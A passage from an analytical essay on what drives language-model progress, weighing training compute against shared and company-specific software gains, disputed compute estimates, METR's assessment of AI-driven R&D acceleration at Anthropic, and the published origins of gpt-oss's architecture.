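M = 10^(δ/β).

For the last period, δ is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from the last period. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was roughly 3.5× a year, consistent with several estimates of total software progress.

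Nearly all of this gain came by the first half of 2024. The middle period's δ of 0.702, slightly above the last period's, implies a 7.8× gain by then and none afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern with a different method, estimating the score that the best models reach at each level of compute. That score hardly changed on MMLU-Pro between models released up to June 2024 and those released over the next nine months, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics.

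The same conversion gives compute factors of 2.3× for DeepSeek and 60.5× for Microsoft, with Nvidia's almost the same as Microsoft's, so developers differ by up to about 61×. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI convert to roughly 10×, 9× and 13×, but none of these three advantages over small developers is statistically significant. Models from the same company also differ widely. Among the major developers' models, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile, after adjusting for release date and developer.

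Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in performance. Shared progress and developer effects together explain another 21 percent, and 47 percent is specific to individual models. Compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the variation only among the best models.

### The best models and the smallest

The top model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and GPT-4.5 in the last. Mertens and colleagues separated the improvement from the first model to the second into its components. They did the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 percent, starting with Google's Flan-UL2 and ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

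| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Scaling, in log-odds | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company-specific advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold steps. Each step adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so the growth in compute adds 2.9, more than the total improvement. The negative model effect means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient than usual for OpenAI, while Llama 2 70B was more efficient than usual for Meta.

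For the small models, compute fell 50-fold and the score rose slightly. Better software made up for the lost compute, and about half of the improvement came from shared progress and half from company-specific advantage. With smaller developers included, compute fell about 8,000-fold.

This contrast depends partly on how one counts the compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the larger model into the smaller one. The study's figure for Minitron covers only the distillation. Training the larger model had already taken about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2, so Minitron took more compute than Flan-UL2 when every step is counted. As with DistilBERT, only a company that already has the larger model saves compute this way.

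Mertens and colleagues calculated that scaling accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, but these headline percentages depend on where the counting of compute starts. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if it starts near 10^18 FLOP, enough to train only a tiny model. If it started at 10^23 FLOP, the shares would be 34 and 78 percent. Neither starting point is more correct, so it is safer to argue from the change in log-odds between two models.

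### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

That change depends heavily on the compute figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has never disclosed. For 16 models, the researchers used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson (2026). He infers parameter counts from prices, benchmark scores, chip supplies, rumours and private contacts, and puts the uncertainty at about a factor of two. He bases his token counts on the parameter counts, so if both are double the true values, the compute estimate is four times too high. Some of his estimates have proved right, including 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3, which xAI's chief executive later confirmed. But MMLU-Pro is one of the benchmarks he uses to estimate a model's size, so for these models the regression explains MMLU-Pro scores with compute figures partly inferred from MMLU-Pro scores.

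The study's figure of 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is probably much too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would have used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would reach only a little over a third of the study's figure. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You said that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips and that he expected no new run of that size until 2027.

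If GPT-4.5 used 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, frontier compute grew about 335-fold rather than 5,000-fold. With the same coefficients, scaling contributes +2.0 of the +2.5, and the model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.4. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from an error in its compute figure. Epoch AI also lists a lower estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would reduce scaling's contribution to +1.5, but it inferred that number from benchmark scores, so the estimate is circular in the same way as Thompson's.

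Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about these estimates and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. Scaling was still the largest contributor at the frontier. The top model in the reduced set was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent and a compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP.

The study overstates the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters over the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 10^25.8 FLOP, the figure in the study. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 18 times less and about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's own slope, a fourfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by about 0.5, while the rise from 30.2 to 73.2 percent is an increase of 1.8. On this comparison, software and data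 produced more than two thirds of the improvement.

The same mistake probably explains why DeepSeek, a company known for efficient training, has the lowest factor of the ten major developers. (The published components for this check also add up to only 1.2, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

DeepSeek-V3, mainly a success of software, and GPT-4.5, mainly a success of scale, came out within about two months of each other. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so the claim that compute drives the frontier still holds in the sense that the best model of the period needed a great deal of it. But a company satisfied with a score of 73 percent could reach it with roughly a hundredth of that compute.

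### A different slope for large models

The main results use one value of β for all 809 models, which range from hobbyists' experiments to GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the 122 models from major developers, and then separately to the half of that group trained with less compute and the half trained with more. Applying their conversion formula to each set of coefficients gives very different estimates of shared progress.

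| Models | Number | β | δ for the last period | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

Among the large models, a tenfold increase in compute adds much less to the log-odds, so matching the same improvement over time takes far more compute. The 51× estimate is very uncertain. Moving δ by one standard error in either direction gives a range of about 14× to 200×, before allowing for error in β. The figures of 2.2× and 1.7× are calculated from values of δ that are not statistically different from zero. Still, frontier models are large, and the study's main finding of modest shared progress at the frontier uses a slope that mostly describes small models.

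The next table repeats the frontier comparison with the lower compute figure and, separately, with the coefficients for large models.

| Log-odds, Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | As published | GPT-4.5 at 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Large-model coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Company-specific advantage | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

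Scaling is still the largest single item in both alternatives. With the large-model coefficients, though, shared progress and company-specific advantage add up to +1.5, nearly as much as scaling. It would be wrong to apply both corrections at once, because overstating the compute of the biggest models makes the slope among large models look flatter than it is. Correcting their compute might therefore raise β again and lower the 51×. Finding out would require refitting the equation with better data, which is possible because the researchers published their dataset and code.

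### The choice of test

Zhang and colleagues used models released up to March 2026 to estimate the highest score a model with 13 billion parameters can reach. Over the period they studied, the estimate rose from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro and from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. By the end, small size was no longer a barrier to solving those math problems. MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, and larger models have more room to store facts.

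Mertens and colleagues checked their results on the same mathematics test. Shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company grew from 41× to 186×. Compute still accounted for about three quarters of the top models' performance.

Some of the progress may also come from training models on the kind of task that a benchmark uses, which is legitimate and different from leaking the answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that newer models seemed to use compute better than older ones on the original MMLU. But once the researchers had trained every model on the task before testing it, old and new models got the same scores from the same compute. If that holds for MMLU-Pro, part of the 7.5× comes from better preparation for multiple-choice tests.

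Wang and Heckel (2026) did something similar for mathematics in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They compared a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family with several versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. The further-trained versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model a short round of reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, with the answer to only one of them, and the gap almost disappeared. Only a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so learning from a stronger model seems to add something that practice on the benchmark doesn't.

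Mertens and colleagues probably biased the study in the other direction by excluding ten reasoning models, for which they had no data on the compute used while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale remained the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. That gain, which arrived in the last months of the study's data, would exceed all the shared progress the study measured.

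### Ideas that every model already uses

Even with better data, this method could not measure the effect of an idea that every model already uses, because a regression estimates effects only from differences between models.

The revised estimate from Gundlach and colleagues is that the switch to the transformer was worth 352× in compute. If we assume for simplicity that every model gained this much, the switch would add 0.789 × log10(352), or about 2.0, to each model's log-odds. The constant β0, which is −21.1, would include all of this gain. Without the transformer, β0 would be −23.1 and GPT-4.5 would score about 42 percent instead of 85. The other coefficients would not change, and neither would scaling's contribution to the improvement since Llama 2.

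*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 such ideas in pretraining alone that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. An idea's place in the equation depends on who adopted it and when. If all developers were using it before October 2022, its effect is included in the constant. If they adopted it together during the next two years, it counts as shared progress. If only some adopted it, it raises the estimates for those companies or for particular models.

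An idea whose benefit grows with compute also increases β, which is a further complication. With the exponent of 0.42 from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM's slope would be 0.789/1.42, or about 0.56. Growing compute 5,000-fold would then have raised the log-odds by 2.1 instead of 2.9. In the equation, this difference counts as an effect of scaling, although it comes from an idea published in a 2017 paper. The exact number means little, because the calculation extrapolates the exponent far beyond the scale of the experiments and assumes that it applies to test scores as well as loss.

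Mertens and colleagues tested whether new ideas had steepened the slope during the years they studied. They estimated a β of 0.64 for the first period and 0.80 for the last. The increase is smaller than its standard error, so it is not statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real change.

### What the two software terms contain

Shared progress and company-specific advantage are broader categories than published and secret ideas, so the study does not directly measure how much papers matter.

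Shared progress includes anything that helped most developers in the same months, such as papers, staff who change jobs, vendors who sell the same data to several customers, and independent discovery of the same trick. It also includes the release of better base models. Many small developers on this leaderboard download a model from a company such as Meta or Alibaba and train it a little further, so 770 of the leaderboard's models are built on only 211 base models. When Meta releases a better base model, everyone who builds on it improves at once, without having to understand how Meta did it. That may be why shared progress is 7.5× for all models but only 2.2× for the major developers. A ban on papers would not stop this kind of shared progress if companies could still release models.

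A company effect can likewise come from cleaner data, better engineers, a stronger model to learn from or a secret algorithm. Mertens and colleagues call all of these "secret sauce." The effect is fixed for the whole period, so if a company discovers something in 2024, the equation attributes part of the benefit to the company's older models and treats the rest as model-specific. Some of the 41× variation within companies could therefore come from secrets discovered partway through the period.

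The label "company-specific" can be misleading. Microsoft has one of the largest company-specific advantages in the study, at 60.5×, even though its basic method was public. Its Phi models are small and learned partly from synthetic textbooks and exercises that larger models had written. Microsoft described this approach in papers from 2023 onwards and let anyone download the finished models, but it did not release the synthetic text.

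## Research inside the labs

Mertens and colleagues could estimate how far one company's models were ahead of another's, but could not tell what the company had done to get ahead. Companies do that work in private, and outsiders got their first substantial data on it in 2026, from stock-market filings, two companies' records of pretraining loss, and an eleven-week visit to Anthropic by outside evaluators.

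### From an idea to a training run

Someone proposes a change to how a model is trained, such as a different optimiser or a new filter for the training data. A researcher, or an AI agent working under a researcher, writes the code and trains small models with and without the change. If the change helps, the team tests it at several larger sizes to see whether it still does. They then test it alongside the other changes planned for the next model, because the gains from different changes overlap. Engineers then have to make the combination run on thousands of chips. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling for part of this work. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", which includes reducing uncertainty before the company pays for a large run.

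All this testing costs much more than training the models that companies release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found this for three companies.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
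| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their totals when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, while the OpenAI total is an outside estimate. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, the speed of the chips and an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computing operations than of the spending.

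AI agents now do much of the coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The speed test has a clear score, but neither figure measures the different skill of choosing which of many possible experiments should get computing time.

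### Labour and research compute

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed a formula for how these inputs combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means the rate of improvement. Labour is the combined work of people and AI systems, adjusted for quality. The exponents mean that 1 percent more labour speeds up progress by about 0.55 percent, and 1 percent more research compute by about 0.45 percent.

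Suppose AI tools double a company's effective labour while its research compute stays the same. Progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the researchers have twice as many experiments to run but no more chips to run them on. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. To double the pace through labour alone, the company would need 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour.

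The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured them well. The formula also implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Some economists think compute is a much stricter bottleneck, in which case extra labour would soon stop helping.

People can easily exaggerate how much AI has added to labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt suggested a demanding test for a fourfold gain. Anthropic should be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have its technical staff work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its staff that productive. By his formula, a fourfold gain would roughly double the pace of software progress even with no extra research compute.

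### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an evaluation organisation, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

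METR measured capability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

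The estimate varies considerably with the choice of models and methods. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable analyses. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and rose to 1.9 only when recent internal models were included. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

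Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Capability grows through training compute and software together, so if compute's contribution kept its old pace, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall 1.9 times. Ho's best guess is that software contributes a 10× gain a year. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, 1 from software and 0.7 from compute. Growth 1.9 times as fast would be 3.2 orders of magnitude a year, and software would have to supply 2.5 of them, about two and a half times as much as before. The calculation assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and any error in Ho's guess carries over to the result.

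METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One employee quoted by METR mentioned another explanation, but Anthropic redacted it, leaving only a placeholder for a "non-AI factor".

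### Who gets the credit

An economist would object to the 80 percent figure because a company whose researchers become more productive will want to buy them more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works this out with Greenblatt's formula. The formula's two exponents add up to one, so the benefit of an extra unit of research compute depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies labour by a factor of K, that ratio rises and each extra chip becomes more valuable. A company that was spending the right amount before should keep buying until its research compute has also grown by a factor of K, assuming the price of compute stays the same.

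Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour provides 55 percent of the gain and research compute 45 percent. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI labour, 36 percent to research compute and 20 percent to other causes.

The answer depends on how much compute Anthropic actually added. If labour rises by K and research compute by K^x, AI's share of their joint effect is

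0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x).

With x = 1 the share is 55 percent. It reaches 80 percent only when x falls to about 0.3, which would mean the company made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal in the model. That could happen if extra compute were hard to get, since chips used for experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports Tadepalli's reply that the cost of each additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He finds it hard to believe that a frontier company would be so slow to move chips to where they are most useful.

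Some of METR's interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked. Testing that many ideas takes chips as well as code. Another researcher said that ideas and compute were the only bottlenecks left. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not research compute.

Greenblatt's formula also makes it hard to explain the acceleration with labour alone. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and research compute has had no effect, labour must have risen about 5.4-fold. If research compute rose as much as labour, a 2.5-fold rise in both would be enough. A 5.4-fold rise is more than the gain Greenblatt considered very unlikely, although his opinion predates the latest models and labour also includes new staff.

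Still, Tadepalli infers the rise in research compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies allocate compute, which would help settle the question. Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, METR could reasonably attribute the compute's effect to AI. The same difficulty arose with the transformer and the data centres that it made worthwhile.

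The split affects whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI research automation, not compute or other inputs, must plausibly explain the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but whether the second condition is met is much less clear if AI's share is 44 percent. Tadepalli also argues that his result favours regulation that limits research compute, since that would slow progress even at a company with very capable agents.

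Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the twofold speed-up as evidence that labour can accelerate progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. This would count against the strictest of the economists' views. But if Anthropic increased its research compute at the same time, the speed-up is a poor test of what labour can do on its own.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Frontier scores on the ECI had already begun to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that this change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If agents had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving about four times as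 fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once. On this account, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

Independent evidence supports an effect of that size. Epoch AI found that, on three of four capability measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

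Nostalgebraist's account rests on sparse data, and two causes could produce the same slope. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's break, but they could have caused Anthropic's a year later. METR's view allows for both causes, with other factors important in late 2025 and AI more important since. If Anthropic's break came from one large switch to reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising in a straight line, but if it came from agents that keep getting better at research, the line should steepen again.

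dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart and found that it could also be a sudden jump with Mythos Preview combined with a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. The jump might come from the size of the model. METR's statement about training compute does not necessarily exclude this. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend set by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. With this many candidates and about a year of data, the doubling itself is better supported than any particular division of the credit for it.

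### Two companies' loss curves

Unlike capability scores, the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show when each company's base models improved.

The earliest models in OpenAI's record are GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4, with about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

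The two lines fitted by Cotra, Denain and their colleague meet in February 2026, when the annual fall in loss increases from 0.022 to 0.156. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second. Getting from 0.76 to the range that OpenAI is waiting for would take another five or six months at the second rate.

The first line makes the early years look steadier than they were. It falls by about 0.07 over roughly three and a quarter years, which is less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Most of the improvement must therefore have come at the beginning, followed by a long stretch with little change. Some of the flatness may be an artefact of OpenAI changing its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are individually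 harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse than they are.

Steady growth in compute can't easily produce a steepening curve. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the irreducible minimum, so each reduction is smaller than the last. OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast, found better techniques, or both.

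The rival explanation from gw, that a delayed scale-up and two years of stored research arrived together, fits this well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's lines meet at almost exactly that date. Spud and GPT-6.2 seem to be five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four, so OpenAI had time to scale up again in between. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should first have to show that it is a better explanation. If gw is right, the slope since February partly reflects OpenAI working through a backlog of scaling and research, and it should flatten when that backlog runs out. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish this from a lasting change in the pace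 of research.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan replied to OpenAI's curve by publishing Anthropic's, which also slopes downwards. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about using it to set limits on AI development, partly because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Gains that the loss does not show

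GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses but ECI scores of 127 and 149, which shows how much that omission can matter. The recent trend in Anthropic's version of the index is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay. If the scales match, the 22-point gap equals about nine months of progress at that pace, or almost a year and a half at the pace before October 2025.

Reinforcement learning probably deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute per answer arrived within a few months of one another. They also depend on one another, since the extra compute does little good until a model has learned to reason at length. OpenAI reports that a model's reasoning does not lower its measured loss, so this change could not have appeared in the loss record.

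Adopting the method did not produce the gain by itself. Anthropic's successive Sonnet models also improved while their loss barely changed. Each improvement required new tasks, graders and experiments, little of which the companies have described in detail.

OpenAI's loss record therefore leaves out most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. A capability index would show that progress, but not which stage of training produced it. Kaplan and Pachocki have both published losses, so outsiders now mostly lack figures on how much compute companies use for post-training and the experiments behind it.

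### Where outside papers enter

Greenblatt's formula has no separate term for papers, but they affect both of its inputs, labour and research compute. A paper that reports what works saves a company the labour of thinking of the idea and the compute of testing the alternatives. Suppose that without papers a company had to spend a fifth of its labour and a fifth of its research compute rediscovering what it would otherwise have read. Its progress on new work would slow by 20 percent. If rediscovery took a fifth of the labour but no extra compute, progress would slow by about 12 percent. The one-fifth figure is invented for illustration, and none of the evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI shows the real fraction.

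METR's findings do make one version of premise 1 more plausible. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled at a time when the leading companies had become more secretive, so a frontier company can speed up without a matching increase in what its competitors publish. But this concerns only the increase, and papers may still support much of Anthropic's earlier pace. Agents might even make papers more useful, since agents can read and test far more of them than the staff could. METR's published account doesn't include an estimate of how many of the successful ideas came from outside the company.

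If OpenAI's stored research produced much of the fall in loss after February 2026, a ban on publishing at the start of that year would have made little difference to the result, because OpenAI already had the ideas. But some of those ideas could have come from papers published in 2024, so a ban that year might have set the company back considerably.

Anthropic, however, described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". If that is true, withholding the information slows those developers and therefore capabilities research across the industry, even though Anthropic's own work continues undisturbed. A company has obvious commercial reasons to err on the side of caution, so the statement is little evidence of how large the effect would be.

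At all three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, more than three quarters of spending on R&D compute went to things other than final training runs. This suggests that a competitor that knew which experiments had succeeded could skip many of the failures and reach the same result for a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three uncertain figures are too few to test it.

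Even a clear pattern would not have shown that papers were responsible. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which would have saved MiniMax experiments even if no one had published anything. If nostalgebraist is right about late 2025, Anthropic's faster pace came from a kind of training that OpenAI had used at scale about a year earlier. METR's account does not establish how much of that training Anthropic worked out for itself.

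## How ideas reach the frontier, published or not

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. In the accompanying document, OpenAI cites a source for most of the models' parts, disclosing where it got many of the ideas behind them.

### Where the parts of gpt-oss came from

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as mixture-of-experts transformers that build on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table gives the earliest work the card cites for each main part. (For rotary encoding the card cites a later journal version of a 2021 paper.)

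| Part | What it does | First publication | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Lets each token draw on earlier ones through attention | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only some of the parameters for each token | Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | Google |
| Alternating attention | Limits every other layer to nearby tokens | Child and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI |
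| Pre-LN | Normalises signals before each block instead of after it | Radford and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals at a stable size | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | University of Edinburgh |
| Grouped-query attention | Cuts the memory that attention needs | Shazeer, 2019; Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | Google |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the signals within each layer | Shazeer, 2020 | Google |
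| Rotary encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Su and colleagues, 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology |
| FlashAttention | Runs attention faster on a chip | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | Stanford University |
| YaRN | Stretches rotary encoding to longer texts | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Nous Research and partners |
| Attention sinks | Let the model pay attention to no token at all | Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | MIT, with Meta and others |
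| Optimiser | Decides how each training step adjusts the parameters | Not disclosed | |
| Reinforcement-learning method | Teaches the model to reason and use tools | Not disclosed | |

Outsiders published nine of the eleven parts that OpenAI identifies, and OpenAI supplied the other two. Four of the nine came from OpenAI's rival Google, and Noam Shazeer wrote or co-wrote a cited paper behind each. University researchers led the work on RMSNorm, FlashAttention and attention sinks. Rotary encoding came from a small Chinese company and YaRN from a group of open-source developers.

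If the count went further back, universities would get some of the credit that now goes to Google, because attention began with a 2014 translation paper from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and mixture-of-experts with a 1991 paper by researchers at MIT and Toronto. The count also gives the transformer and RMSNorm equal weight, although the transformer cuts the compute needed at frontier scale by a factor of hundreds. And it credits whoever published an idea first, who may not have been the first to have it.

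OpenAI had little choice about revealing the architecture, because nobody can run a downloaded model without it. But the parameters don't show how the company trained them, and the card is vague about this. It names no optimiser, describes the training text only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and attributes the models' reasoning to "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3".

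A released model may also leave out its developer's best methods. OpenAI could have chosen well-known parts for gpt-oss to keep better ones secret. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, it released GPT-5, which Epoch AI scores at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b. The difference could equally come from extra compute, better data or a secret design. The gpt-oss release did include one in-house detail, a variant of SwiGLU that OpenAI calls "unconventional".

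### The optimiser that began as a blog post

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, names the two parts that OpenAI left out, the reinforcement-learning method and the optimiser. The method is DeepSeek's own GRPO. DeepSeek trained most of the network with Muon and the rest with AdamW, which two researchers at the University of Freiburg published in 2017. Papers such as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) trace Muon to an unusual source, a 2024 blog post by Keller Jordan and colleagues.

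An ordinary optimiser can push a layer's parameters hard in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens out the push. It repeatedly replaces the strength s of each direction with

a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

until all the strengths are close to 1. DeepSeek applies the formula ten times. The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which more than triple a weak push each time but turn a strength of 1 into 0.70. The last two rounds use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which turn 0.70 into 0.97 and then 1.00. The two-stage scheme is DeepSeek's change to a version it took from Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

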